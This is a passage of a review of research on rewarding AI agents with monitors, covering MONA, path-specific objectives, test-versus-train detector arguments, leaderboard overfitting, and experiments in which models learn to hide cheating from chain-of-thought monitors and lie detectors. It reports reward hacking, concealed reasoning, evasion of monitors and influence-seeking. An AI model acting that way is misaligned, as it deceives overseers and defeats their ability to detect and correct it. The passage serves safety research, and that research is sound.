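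The guarantee assumes that tampering shifts the scores of all questions equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score only for questions about themselves. The method also needs accurate approval, which in the experiment came from a network trained beforehand on the true rewards.

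This last requirement limits decoupling's use for monitors. If the software company uses its monitor as the supervisor, decoupling removes the agent's incentive to alter the monitor's files or settings. But the agent is still trained to win the monitor's approval, so if the monitor approves a well-disguised cheat, training will reinforce that kind of cheating.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts from a more general problem. It calls parts of an agent's environment *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want them to be like and deliberately influencing them can easily do harm. A user's political beliefs are one example. Another is a measure of the agent's performance that a second agent relies on, which describes a monitor in a multi-agent system quite well.

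Leaving a delicate variable out of the reward formula does not remove the incentive to influence it, because the variable may affect something the formula includes. Suppose the company rewards each agent only for passing tests, but the orchestrator gives easier tasks to agents with few alarms. An agent's submission can still affect its reward through alarms, because they influence which tasks it gets later.

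A path-specific objective counts every effect of an action on reward except the effects that pass through the delicate variable. To compute it, the trainers choose a default action or policy and estimate what the delicate variable would be under it. They then score each possible action as if the variable had that value. In symbols, they replace U(a, Z_a) with U(a, Z_b), where a is the agent's action, b is the default, and Z_a and Z_b are the values the delicate variable would take under a and b.

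Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. The path-specific objective scores the short way as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. It still responds to where the person is but has no incentive to move them.

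The software team's trainers could simulate the tasks the agent would have received with a typical alarm record, and calculate its reward from those. A hidden cheat would then earn no more than a visible one, so separating the reward from the monitor protects the monitor's readings. This separation doesn't stop the cheating, because the tests still reward any cheat more than an honest failure.

Farquhar and colleagues show that decoupled approval is a special case of their approach, in which the feedback mechanism is the delicate variable and the default is another draw from the agent's own policy. The approach also works for selecting among models. In a simulated recommender system, they trained a population of models and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best. Scoring the models for replacement with a path-specific objective reduced the drift in users' preferences, with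 little loss of accuracy.

The drift continued, however, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable *stable* if behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it, and they regard proving stability as an open problem. Their method also needs a simulator or extra assumptions, because no experiment can isolate the effect along one causal path beyond a single time step.

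### Myopic training with far-sighted approval

An agent may also evade a monitor now to earn a reward later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, addresses this with *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

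Under ordinary training, an agent has an incentive at each step to control all later states and rewards. MONA limits that incentive to the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only those whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer.

In one of their experiments, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided, from the rewritten text alone, whether to grant the loan. A second model monitored the rewriting and penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

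Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. Under MONA, the model made about the best decisions possible without that information, and changing the nationality made no difference. The monitor's penalties were close to zero in both cases, so the researchers could not tell from them whether a model had stopped using nationality or learned to conceal it.

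The monitor in this experiment was part of the reward, so it was not a diagnostic. MONA worked by removing the later reward for evading the monitor. That later reward returned when the researchers based approval on outcomes. They had a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result to score the rewriting. The model again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, this time for the frozen copy to use.

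MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step, such as hard-coding the expected answers, or remove the incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. It may also reduce performance, because an agent can't learn an excellent strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred more monitoring. But they compared training against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and advised against full-horizon reinforcement learning with such a monitor unless the developer could tolerate hidden reasoning.

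Approval is also hard to build. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the released results for a small grid world in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice. Agents used this hack in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary training and in none under MONA with perfect approval. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with learned approximations. The best of these runs also produced no hacking, but the agent did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, against roughly a million in the original work, so the agent may not have learned enough to find the hack.

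Decoupled approval, path-specific objectives and MONA all change a model's incentives during training, but none of them prevents the company from choosing the finished model that sets off the fewest alarms.

### Do trained agents seek reward?

Causal influence diagrams show what an agent would gain by influencing a monitor if it maximised a given utility. They do not show whether training produces agents that pursue reward or anything else about their own training. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training generally does not produce such agents. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

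According to Turner, reward reinforces whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. Thoughts about reward grow stronger only if they were already contributing to the behaviour. So a robot that later finds out that a button delivers its reward has no particular reason to press it. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing the button could train it to stop clearing up rubbish.

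Turner argues that agents need not want reward even though training selects them for high reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that mainly pursue it. If the robot earns reward only when rubbish reaches the bin, training selects equally for getting reward and for putting rubbish in the bin. Turner limits the argument to certain common training algorithms, holds parts of it only weakly and expects agents to have some secondary interest in reward. The essay does not analyse how starting from a pretrained language model affects the argument, which matters for coding agents because such a model may already have concepts of reward and monitoring.

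*The behavioral selection model* starts from the observation that a pattern in an agent's reasoning gains influence if it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected. Several motives can produce equally successful behaviour in training. An agent might seek reward or selection for its own sake, or seek selection to further a long-term goal. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing users, which is close to what Turner describes. The argument for the more general motives is that they also work on unfamiliar tasks, where a patchwork may not include a suitable drive. But according to the essay, a patchwork could be enough if training uses only a few kinds of reward, and selection is only one influence on the motives that emerge.

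*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, extends this argument by claiming that if reward-seeking agents are plausible, so are agents that seek other things closely tied to selection. One kind seeks the highest return on its current action. Another, the *influence-seeker*, tries to be the model that people deploy, even if that means giving up reward.

The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Turner's reply refutes the inference that selection for reward must produce a desire for reward, but Redwood Research's argument needs only the weaker claim that such desires are among the motives that do well under selection. The two sides still disagree about how often training produces these desires, which probably depends on how varied the training is and how much the agent knows about it.

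If Turner is right, a monitor with zero weight in the reward is a fairly secure diagnostic. No update depends on its alarm, so training would never directly reinforce evasion. The main danger would be that behaviour reinforced for other reasons happens to be harder to detect.

A reward-seeking agent that knows the monitor has zero weight in its reward has no reason to hide from it. A visible cheat and a hidden one earn the same reward, and hiding takes effort. Redwood Research therefore expects developers to notice such agents at first, partly through high-quality checks kept out of training. But if the agent thinks an alarm might affect its reward, it has some reason to avoid one, even if the weight is actually zero.

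The same monitor is not a diagnostic for an influence-seeker. An alarm can lead the manager to withdraw or retrain the agent, which the agent is trying to prevent, so it has an incentive to avoid the alarm even though the alarm has never affected its reward. Redwood Research adds that developers who keep removing the agents they catch may end up with influence-seekers, since those are the hardest to catch. "Merely keeping the evaluations out of the training loop isn't enough", it concludes, because other changes to training can also teach agents to avoid notice.

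The company can check whether the alarm feeds into its training code, release decisions or orchestrator, but it cannot inspect an agent's motives in the same way. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the 2025 essay, points out that very different motives can produce the same behaviour during training, so good behaviour there does not show which motives an agent has. The paper also predicts that motives will change after training, as agents reflect, remember and communicate with one another. A monitor that was a diagnostic when the company released its agents might therefore stop being one, even if the company kept using it in the same way.

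## Testing with a detector compared with training on it

A company that keeps its monitor out of the reward still has to decide what to do when a newly trained agent fails a check. It can discard the agent and train another, or keep training the same agent until it passes. Both options select for agents that pass the check, but according to an argument that alignment researchers debated in 2025, their results are very different, and training a new agent is better than giving up or training against the detector.

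### Discarding the failures

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an *aligned* model, meaning one that tries to do what its developers intend. Only 10% of the ideas produce one. The developer also has a detector, which 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. The detector is easy to fool, because a small change to the parameters of any misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

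A developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, tests it once at the end and discards it if it fails, repeating this until a model passes. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 would produce aligned models, of which 90 would pass, and 900 would produce misaligned models, of which 90 would also pass. A passing model therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with 10% before testing. Since 18% of models pass, the search takes about 5.6 training runs on average.

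Suppose the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. For a misaligned model, the easiest way to escape the penalty may be the small change that fools the detector. If this happens every time, all 1,000 models pass, 900 of them are still misaligned, and the chance that a passing model is aligned is 10%. Anyone who applied Bayes' rule with the detector's old error rates would still get 50%. The 50% for discarding follows from the assumptions, but the 10% for training is a guess about which changes training finds first, which only experiments with detectors in the reward can test.

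Discarding the models that fail a detector leaves the passing models unchanged and in their original proportions. Penalising failures during training creates new passing models, and nothing ensures that they resemble the ones that would have passed anyway. Similarly, an optician can find out who has good eyesight by asking strangers to read the bottom line of a chart, but if the optician publishes the chart and pays people for each correct letter, those with poor eyesight will memorise it.

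### Four premises

The calculation treats each attempt as an independent draw, but the ideas on one list probably come from people who read the same papers and share the same misconceptions. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that it is hard and none does. A developer who retries until a model passes will eventually get one in both cases, so that model has only a 10% chance of being aligned. Retrying is then no better than training on the detector, just as extra attempts did not help when the coding agent cheated in all ten. The chance does depend on the number of failures, however. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with 10% for one that passes on the second and about 1% for one that passes on the third. In a milder case, where it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas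 work or that none do, retrying until a model passes gives about a 35% chance that it is aligned.

The detector's error rates also have to stay the same across the models that the list of ideas produces. If some ideas yield more capable models that recognise the test, so that 30% of misaligned models pass instead of 10%, the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 25%. Models can learn to recognise the test even when training includes no penalty based on the detector, for example because the training text describes the test.

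Five or six training runs may be affordable for a small model but far too expensive for a very large one. A developer may also need many more runs than this average, since there is a 14% chance that ten in a row will fail. If a developer can afford only three runs, and releases the third regardless of its result when the first two fail, the released model will be aligned 23% of the time.

The last premise, that the search is unguided, is probably the least realistic. Developers usually look at what went wrong with a failed model and change something, rather than discarding it and picking another idea at random. If they adjust each failed model until it passes, and their adjustments only hide the problem, every model eventually passes and 10% are aligned, as with the penalty. To match the 50% from discarding, the adjustments would have to fix about half of the misaligned models that fail.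 That seems optimistic unless the developers understand what caused the failure.

Even if all four premises hold, the gain depends on the detector and the starting odds. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models pass only twice as often as misaligned ones, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Several weak detectors can match a strong one if their mistakes are independent. A model that passed seven such 2:1 detectors would have a 56% chance of being aligned, but seven detectors that miss the same misaligned models would help little more than one.

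### When training on the test is better

A reply to this argument objects that it compares the two policies while holding fixed something that training can change. Write the odds of an event as its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Bayes' rule then says

odds(aligned, given a pass) = P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned) × odds(aligned).

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much a pass tells the developer. In the example it is 9, and the starting odds are 1 to 9, which gives even odds. Training on the test will usually lower the likelihood ratio, but it may also raise the share of models that are aligned before anyone tests them:

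| Use of the test | Aligned before testing | Likelihood ratio | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Trained on, models only learn to pass | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Trained on, some models improve | 25% | 3 | 50% |
| Trained on, most models improve | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| Trained on, misaligned models pass more often | 60% | 0.5 | 43% |

In the fourth row, the test has become useless, but the developer is still better off than if it had held the test back, and it needs only one training run. This could happen if models are too weak to fool the test early in training, so the penalty pushes them towards good behaviour, and if that behaviour persists as they become more capable. The last row could describe a test that counts how many mistakes a model admits to. Well-meaning models would still admit some while others would learn to admit none, so discarding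 the models that fail the test would make things worse.

The reply is right that no general rule favours holding a test back. Its favourable example is difficult to apply in practice, however, because the developer has to know that the proportion of aligned models has risen to 60%. If the test is held back, the developer can use the Rogan–Gladen correction to recover the starting proportion from the 18% of models that pass: (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 10%. Once training has made every model pass, the test gives the same result whether 60% of them are aligned or 10%.

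The reply also suggests learning from failures instead of only discarding the models that fail. A developer could train several cheap models on each idea, see which ideas tend to fail, and drop those. If every model from the same idea turned out the same way, and the detector's mistakes on them were independent, an idea whose models passed twice would have a 90% chance of being a good one. The developer gets more information from the test this way, but is now using it to guide the search and consulting it far more often.

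### Choosing the best of many

A company may also train several candidates and keep the one with the best score. This is best-of-n sampling with models instead of answers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, worked out how far such a choice can move the outcome from a single random draw. If π is the original distribution and π_n the distribution of the winner among n independent draws, the KL divergence between them satisfies

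D(π_n ‖ π) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Many earlier papers, including Gao and colleagues' work on overoptimisation, had treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues disproved that with a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. For that model, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases. The formula is nearly exact when each possible output is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the draws.

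The bound is 1.4 for ten candidates and 5.9 for a thousand, so the pressure grows slowly. Choosing among n candidates also makes any kind of candidate at most n times as common. If one candidate in a million has a particular trick for fooling the detector, the best of 100 will have it at most one time in 10,000. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can turn the same trick into the agent's normal behaviour.

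A pass mark limits selection further. If 18% of candidates pass and the company picks one of them at random, no candidate is more than 5.6 times as likely to be chosen as it would be without the test, even if the company is prepared to try thousands. A company that always looks for the highest score moves further into the tail as it tries more candidates, and that is where the heavy-tailed errors described in the previous sections cause harm. This is a good reason to fix a pass mark in advance and stop at the first candidate that reaches it.

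### Reusing a held-back test

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem with *holdout sets*, which are examples kept out of training and used to estimate how well a model will do on new cases. The estimate is fair the first time, but it can become too optimistic if the same set is used many times to choose or adjust models.

The company can test a great many models if it designs them all before testing any. By a standard inequality, the chance that any of k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k exp(−2ε²n), where n is the number of test cases. With 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, a single score is accurate to within 1.4 percentage points, a thousand scores are all accurate to within 2.3, and a million to within 3.0. The inequality does not apply if the experimenter sees how earlier models did before designing the next, which *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes as the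 adaptive case. The later models then depend on the test cases, and their scores can be much too high.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition in which entrants submit answers to n hidden yes-or-no questions and see only their total score. The attacker submits k lists of random answers, keeps the roughly half that score slightly above 50% by luck, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The vote combines the lists' small advantages, so its score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n). The attacker has still learned nothing about the subject and would score 50% on new questions.

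This can happen without anyone intending an attack. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 random noise variables unrelated to the labels. The analyst took the seemingly careful step of keeping only variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both. A classifier built from 500 of these variables was right more than 63% of the time on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

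Their remedy, called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout set:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The algorithm computes it on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If the two values are close, it returns the training value. The analyst learns only that they were close.
4. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout value with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
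5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The number of questions the analyst can then ask grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy estimate of 63%.

Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler guarantee based on how much the analyst has learned. After b yes-or-no answers there are at most 2^b possible histories, so the chance that the next check misleads is at most 2^b times what it would be with fresh data. For a test of 10,000 cases, the chance of an error above 5 percentage points is still below one in a billion after 40 answers. For a test of 1,000 cases, the bound guarantees nothing after seven answers. The software company is unlikely to have even 1,000 confirmed cheats, so it should limit how often it consults the test. Reporting pass or fail instead of an exact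 alarm rate reveals less each time, so the company can consult the test more often before the guarantee runs out.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm applies the same idea to leaderboards. It reports a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. In the worst case, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies it by ten. The Ladder's error bound grows by only about a quarter over the same increase. In a test with 4,000 hidden answers, the voting attack produced a badly inflated score on an ordinary leaderboard, while the Ladder's score stayed within the range expected from chance.

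These methods protect only against errors that come from the particular choice of test cases. They guarantee that a score on the holdout set is close to the score on new cases from the same source. If a monitor never detects cheating through configuration files, it will miss such cheating on new submissions too, and a developer who searches for agents that pass can drift towards agents that cheat this way without overfitting to the holdout set.

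### How much overfitting happens in practice

These results suggest that the most heavily used test sets in machine learning should be unreliable by now. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had been competing for almost ten years. They built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

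The pattern of these losses does not fit overfitting. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test sets, the most recent models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. Instead, the order of the models hardly changed, and the best models lost the least. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and each extra point on ImageNet to about 1.1. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images.

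Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner comparison. It scores every submission on two parts of the test set, usually split at random, but shows entrants only one of the scores until the competition ends. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The two scores mostly agreed, and even among the top submissions the gap was typically under one percentage point. The exceptions were a competition with a public test set of just 90 cases, one with about 4,000 cases from only seven people, and one in which the two parts were not split at random.

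Blum and Hardt offer a reason the damage is often so small. If people use the holdout set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best, they are in effect running the Ladder themselves. People also submit models they have some reason to think are good, not random answers.

To measure the effect directly, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks and deliberately chose settings such as the learning rate by their test-set scores, each time from 30 random configurations. Compared with choosing on a separate validation set, this raised the reported accuracy by about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a small language task. In 35 of 40 cases, the average gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. When every model was tuned on the test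 set, the rankings were the same as with the validation set on three tasks, and on each of the other two, one pair of nearly equal models changed places. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that about 60% of the tuning runs it analysed showed no such effect.

Fregonara and colleagues describe random search as a weak way of exploiting a test set, because it chooses each configuration without using earlier results. Their experiment is therefore good evidence about the unguided search in the argument about discarding models, but weaker evidence about developers who study each failure before trying again. The rankings also held only because all the models exploited the test set equally. When one model had access to the test set and its rivals did not, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival they would otherwise have trailed. A preserved ranking is also little help to a company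 that wants to know whether misconduct is below 2%, because it needs an accurate estimate of the rate.

### Language-model leaderboards

Companies have stronger reasons to exploit language model leaderboards, and more ways to do it. Chatbot Arena ranks models by letting the public vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. Singh and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that also competes on the leaderboard, recommended that the Arena publish every score and limit private versions, for example to three at a time.

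How much 27 attempts can inflate a score depends on how similar the versions are, since the best of 27 near-copies scores hardly higher than any one of them. In the scenarios considered in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026), 27 related versions are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. The paper also examines 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on another leaderboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically meaningful even assuming no private testing, so hidden selection could matter only for the other three.

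Training on the test, or on material like it, has much larger effects. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that increase may be real improvement on the kind of question Arena users ask. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports on small, old models trained directly on public test sets. One scored 92% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 80.9% for the best model on the official leaderboard. These models did not get comparable results on tests that were not in their training data.

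This also happens outside experiments. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four openly available base models some solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after answering. Some wrote out further questions from the same test, with the official answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, in one case including a spelling mistake. When the researchers counted every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last among the four. This rule is harsh, because the model could probably have solved some of those items anyway, but two of the other models lost only about 1.5 points under it.

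The same researchers gave two coding agents altered versions of 89 familiar tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may have been harder, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the agents had been trained on the originals. More specific evidence about Kimi-K3.1-Pro came from another benchmark. On 9 of its 63 tasks, the agent mentioned what appeared to be requirements of the hidden tests, though these weren't in its instructions or in anything it had seen while working. Its predecessor did this on one task.

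## Experiments that put a monitor into the reward

The case for discarding models that fail a check, instead of penalising them, depended on a guess about what models learn from a penalty. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tested that guess by making a monitor's verdict part of the reward. They chose tasks on which they could also measure misconduct without the monitor, so they could tell whether a model had stopped misbehaving or had learned to hide it.

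### Monitors that read a coding agent's reasoning

The best-known of these studies is OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). It starts with a monitor outside the reward. While OpenAI was training a frontier reasoning model on coding tasks, GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, checked its work for cheating. The reasoning model had discovered two tricks that spread to nearly every task. It could end the program before all the tests had run, or raise an exception that skipped them. A simple text search could find both tricks afterwards, so the researchers could count the cases the monitor had missed.

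GPT-4o caught 60% of these cheats when it saw only the agent's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also saw the chain of thought. The text search confirmed 81% of the alarms raised without the chain of thought and 77% of those raised with it, though some of the remaining alarms may have been for other kinds of cheating. Both tricks were crude and very common, so the figures are weak evidence about rare or subtle cheats. Baker and colleagues found few cheats that the monitor had missed, but they had not searched for them systematically.

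In the next experiment, they used a less capable agent that could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. They counted an attempt as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed at least one of the original tests. This count is a lower bound because it leaves out other cheats, such as hard-coded answers. They now gave GPT-4o only the chain of thought.

One agent was rewarded for passing the tests. It cheated increasingly during training, and from about halfway the monitor caught nearly all of the cheating because the agent wrote openly about its plans. A second agent was rewarded only if it passed the tests without setting off the monitor. Throughout training it solved more tasks honestly than the first agent, and it cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's sensitivity fell almost to zero. Both the misconduct rate *p* and the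 sensitivity *s* had fallen, but a manager who saw only the alarms would have attributed the whole drop in alarms to *p*.

Baker and colleagues compared the two agents using the monitor as a filter. Each agent could attempt a task up to 32 times, and the researchers kept the first attempt that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor produced more honest solutions than the other agent and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among its accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while it stayed low for the other agent. But by the middle of training, the other agent, which cheated openly, often had all 32 attempts rejected. In this experiment, discarding flagged work kept hidden cheating down better than penalising it, but left more tasks unfinished.

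Baker and colleagues point out that a developer who could measure the true rate of cheating could stop training at the right moment and keep the early gains. They add that such a measurement may not be available for more complex tasks.

The main reason for caution about this result is that the monitor read the agent's reasoning but not its actions. In a comment discussed in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay in favour of more training of this kind, Josh Levy argues that this made concealment the easiest option, because the agent had to hide its intentions but not the cheating itself. If the monitor had also read its actions, he suggests, honest work might have been easier. Baker and colleagues agree that such simple cheats could go unnoticed only because the monitor did not see actions. They also think that complex cheats may still require visible reasoning, though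 less so as models improve. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a monitor that reads only reasoning ineffective, but it doesn't show whether the same would happen to a monitor that also reads actions.

### Lie detectors in preference learning

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, got either honesty or evasion depending on the conditions. They built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a lie that the background contradicts. They used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector that reads a model's internal states. They then used the detector to help label the rest, simulating human raters who like a lie unless it is exposed. An undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, so the simulated raters preferred an undetected lie to the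 truth about 73% of the time.

Suppose a model trained on these labels could not tell which lies the detector would catch. With a sensitivity of *s*, lying would earn on average

2(1 − s) − s = 2 − 3s

points. Honesty earns 1 point, so it would pay better whenever *s* was above one third. The models in fact went on lying at much higher sensitivities. When Cundy and Gleave used a reinforcement learning method called GRPO and a detector with a sensitivity below about 70%, the models lied in more than 85% of their answers. At 70% sensitivity, indiscriminate lying would have earned −0.1 points on average, so the models must have learned which lies would pass. The detector used in training did indeed miss nearly all of them.

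With more sensitive detectors, the same method produced mostly honest models. One model trained with a detector of 95% sensitivity lied in 8% of its answers, compared with 93% for a model trained with a detector of 57% sensitivity.

The amount of exploration also mattered. Under GRPO, a model tries several answers to each question, so it can discover what the detector misses. Under DPO, an alternative method, the model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and doesn't try new answers. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detector sensitivities, and the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse, without the sudden jump seen under GRPO.

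The third factor was the KL penalty for moving away from the original model, which was fairly honest in this case. When the detector's sensitivity was about 68%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. The strength of the penalty made much less difference when the sensitivity was about 91%. Cundy and Gleave got the higher sensitivity by lowering the same detector's alarm threshold, which raised the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%.

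This explains their advice to use detectors with a sensitivity above 90%, which is well above the level at which GRPO models turned deceptive and makes the result depend less on the penalty. They also recommend methods with little exploration, strong regularisation towards a trusted model, and a held-out monitor to check whether the model has adapted to the detector used in training.

The held-out monitor is probably the most important of the four, because 90% sensitivity is not a fixed safety limit. GRPO models learn from a reward model trained on the labels, and Cundy and Gleave think models were honest at 91% sensitivity because this reward model failed to learn from the few lies the detector missed. When they gave the reward model the true scores to learn from, models generally lied more at the same sensitivity. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses, which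 would raise the required sensitivity, but lie detectors of this kind also improve with model size.

The study used one dataset, simulated raters, and models of at most 8 billion parameters that their developers had already trained to be honest. It also applied the detector to the same kind of examples the detector had learned from, which a company could not count on. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) reports a similar pattern in more realistic coding tasks, where agents start to hard-code test answers on their own. Training against a deception detector left some models honest and made others conceal their cheating. Honesty required both a large enough penalty for deception and strong regularisation.

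### The same reading from honest and dishonest runs

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, got very different agents from the same settings, which suggests that a developer can't simply look up safe ones. They trained a model of 8 billion parameters, with weak regularisation, on coding tasks adapted from *The Obfuscation Atlas*. The model earned its reward by passing one visible test, and hidden tests showed whether the program worked.

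They tried three monitors. One was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states. The other two estimated how early in its reasoning the agent had settled on its final answer, because an agent that hard-codes an answer can do so from the start. All three had passed the same check before training, though none was very accurate. Given one cheat and one honest solution, they ranked the cheat as more suspicious 73% to 78% of the time. Zhou and Tao trained three agents against each monitor, changing only the random seed:

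| Monitor in the reward | Monitor's typical reading after training | Share of attempts that cheated, by run |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98% |
| Early commitment, five checkpoints | 0 | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| Early commitment, one checkpoint | 0 | 9%, 13%, 93% |
| Probe on internal states | Almost 0 | 95%, 96%, 97% |

The six agents trained against the early-commitment monitors all had a median suspicion score of zero, yet three cheated in 9% to 16% of attempts and the other three in about 90%. Average scores were no better at showing how much an agent cheated. With the one-checkpoint monitor, the agent that cheated most had the lowest average score.

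The probe failed because Zhou and Tao had validated it on internal states at the end of the agent's code but read it during training at a later point, after an added question and answer. Its score there was practically zero from the first recorded step, so it exerted almost no pressure. The agents behaved much as they would have without a monitor, but a company that looked only at the score would have seen no sign of a problem.

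Three runs per monitor are too few to rank the monitors, and training lasted only 120 steps, so the agents that cheated less might have changed with more training. Neither limitation affects the main finding, because two agents with the same monitor reading and different behaviour are enough to establish it. Zhou and Tao conclude that developers need a separate check on behaviour, such as the hidden tests used in their study.

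### When two rewards conflict

Max Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict the outcome before training in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (2026). They divide the reward into one part that depends only on the final output and another that depends only on the text of the chain of thought. The output reward shapes the computation the model has to perform, while the reasoning reward shapes what it writes. They assume that the model starts out describing its computation fairly openly. What happens next depends on how the two parts fit together:

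- The rewards are *in conflict* if text that earns a high reasoning reward cannot describe the computation that earns a high output reward. Monitorability should fall.
- They are *orthogonal* if some text can do both. A reward for writing in capital letters is an example, since a model can announce a cheat in capitals as well as in lower case. Monitorability should stay the same.
- They are *aligned* if writing text that scores well leads the model to computations that also improve the output, as when a trainer rewards sound steps in a proof. Monitorability should rise.

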